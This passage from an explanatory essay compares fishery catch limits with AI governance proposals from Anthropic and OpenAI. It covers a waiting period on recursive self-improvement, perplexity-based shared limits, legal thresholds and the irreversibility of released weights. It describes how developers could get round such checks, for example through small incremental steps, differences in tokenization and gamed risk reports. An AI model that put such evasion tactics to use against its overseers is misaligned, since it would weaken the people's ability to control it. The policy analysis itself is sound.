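Neither reply gives METR any authority. Amodei seems to accept this, since his plan for legislation, published on 30 November, would require both embedded evaluators and outside testing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that a government agency, or a third party it licensed, would run the tests, and that the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

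He cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. That precedent is mixed, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers but did not make the bank fix its known weaknesses in time.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to steer safely. His plan includes a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

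This rule is useful because the wait applies even if every test is reassuring. If the true margin is smaller than it looked, people have time to find out before the new model helps shrink it further.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long each generation of models takes to develop. If a company needs 120 days to develop each model and can do nothing useful while it waits, a 14-day wait slows it by about 10 per cent and a 90-day wait by 43 per cent. These are upper bounds, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model.

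A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps that are each too small to count as a large gain. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which research is for safety. A better method for training models to follow instructions, for example, could make them both safer and more capable.

The blog makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when it is ready to start. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something, since false statements in a prospectus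 carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had access to the schedule and permission to publish their findings.

One company's restraint doesn't bind its rivals, either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a law imposed the 90-day wait on every American company and Chinese developers kept their pace, American companies would lose about five months of progress a year, according to the upper-limit calculation above. A six-month lead would then last just over a year. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect models against theft and copying,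 which might preserve the lead but would not make Chinese developers wait.

### A limit that rivals share

OpenAI has proposed something closer to a harvest control rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had suggested a measure that rival companies could use to set such limits, and published OpenAI's scores as a first step.

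A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. *Log-perplexity* is the average of

−ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that is torn between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicts correctly with certainty has a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

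Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of around 2, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit not to cross an agreed level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next level. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the idea and reported a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026).

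An agreed limit would remove the excuse that strictness is pointless because rivals will carry on. It would also be harder to move at the last moment, since no company could rewrite it alone. But the current proposal has no penalty for crossing the limit, and nobody has settled who would decide whether the milestone had been reached.

The measure also has faults that fishery scientists would recognise. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. The model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token and seems well within the limit, while the one that divides it into 1,600 has a loss of 0.65 per token and seems to have crossed it. Dividing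 the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, though companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

A more serious fault is that perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed all of that improvement.

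Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this gap in models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Developers would probably also put more effort into methods the cap ignored, as fishing crews buy better gear when a rule limits the number of boats.

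Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems, according to Mint's *Explained*, and proposes using other measurements as well. He also warns that as perplexity approaches the lowest level the data allow, which nobody knows, smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in ability. This closely resembles hyperstability, because the indicator would move least when the true margin was shrinking fastest. Developers who watched only perplexity could mistake a slowing curve for safety.

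### Thresholds in law

A developer can drop a voluntary limit whenever it changes its mind, so both companies now say they want legal limits. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). ypyl's *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) adds that the requirement would have applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

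A regulator can check a threshold based on training computation before training starts, and reassuring test results can't change the count. But as methods improve, developers need less computation to produce the same ability. If the amount needed falls by two thirds a year, a threshold set at exactly the level needed to cover dangerous models today will be nine times too high in two years. Lawmakers would have to lower it regularly, even in years when nothing had gone wrong.

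The newer proposals rely more on capability. Under Amodei's November principles, the authorities could stop the training or use of models that reach a given capability level without meeting the matching safety and security standards. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also calls for national rules based on capability, with mandatory independent assessment. Such thresholds track the danger more closely but bring back the problem of tests that understate what a model can do. Amodei would also require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, which would at least stop companies from judging the danger only by the models they sell.

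A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks is only as strong as those frameworks. California already requires this of large developers, but thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law alongside its main policy, and doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Lehane's post backs two California bills, one to set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks and another to set independence standards for AI auditors. Given what happened in Gujarat, the important question is whether companies would still choose and pay these assessors and auditors.

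### What rigid limits cost

Strict rules have drawbacks even when they work. The invented buffers above reduced the catch by 9 to 17 per cent, and closing a fishery can ruin towns whose people have no other work. Slower AI could delay treatments for diseases, a harm Amodei knows personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, add that automated research might be made safe enough to bring benefits faster than today. They recommend preparing now for a slowdown that may never be needed, using measures that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated.

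Rules also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that rules made too early could be badly designed and hold back progress, while waiting for mature ones could take decades. He preferred that companies adopt rough commitments quickly and keep revising them. His argument is strong for thresholds that nobody yet knows how to write, but permission to revise also allowed companies to narrow thresholds as their models approached them.

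A compromise would let a company tighten a limit immediately but delay any loosening, perhaps by a year. A company with a good reason to loosen a limit could still do so, but it would have to decide before it knew which of its models would benefit.

False alarms are harder to fix. Suppose a serious danger arises once in 50 years, and an indicator gives a warning in 90 per cent of dangerous years and 10 per cent of safe ones. It will then give more than five false warnings for every true one. People who have closed a fishery or delayed a product for nothing will resist the next time. Tech Trenches reacts to Amodei's warnings in this way, having "heard this song since 2019". The earlier warnings are poor evidence about much more capable models, but they make the present one easier to dismiss. Graduated rules reduce this problem, because a false alarm that reduces the catch by a tenth, or delays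 a product by a fortnight, damages trust less than one that stops everything.

Regulation can also reduce competition. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI's answer to this concern is to apply the rules only to the few laboratories building the most capable models. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about the officials who would control it. That complaint is a good reason to give regulators clear criteria and require them to explain their decisions, though it applies equally to the executives who now make these decisions alone.

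Others think the proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Once a system fell under the ban, there would be no margin to argue about, but someone would still have to measure whether a system was that powerful.

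### A mistake that cannot be surveyed again

Fishery rules can tolerate some errors because managers get another chance. Scientists survey the stock again the next year, managers use the formula to adjust the quota, and some depleted stocks grow back, as southern bluefin tuna has begun to do. Other stocks take decades to recover or never do, but even then a government can stop the fishing.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them if it later discovers a mistake. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model. The margin at release must therefore cover everything that users will later learn to do with the model. If they found ways to double its effective ability every year, an eightfold margin would last three years, and measuring the model again would not restore it.

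A company that only sells access to a model can withdraw it or add safeguards after release, much as a fishery manager can cut a quota, unless someone steals the weights. According to The Straits Times, better protection against theft was one of Anthropic's two reasons for delaying its next model, and the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. If a model's weights will be public, only checks made before release can enforce the limit, because tightening the rule after a bad reading would be too late.
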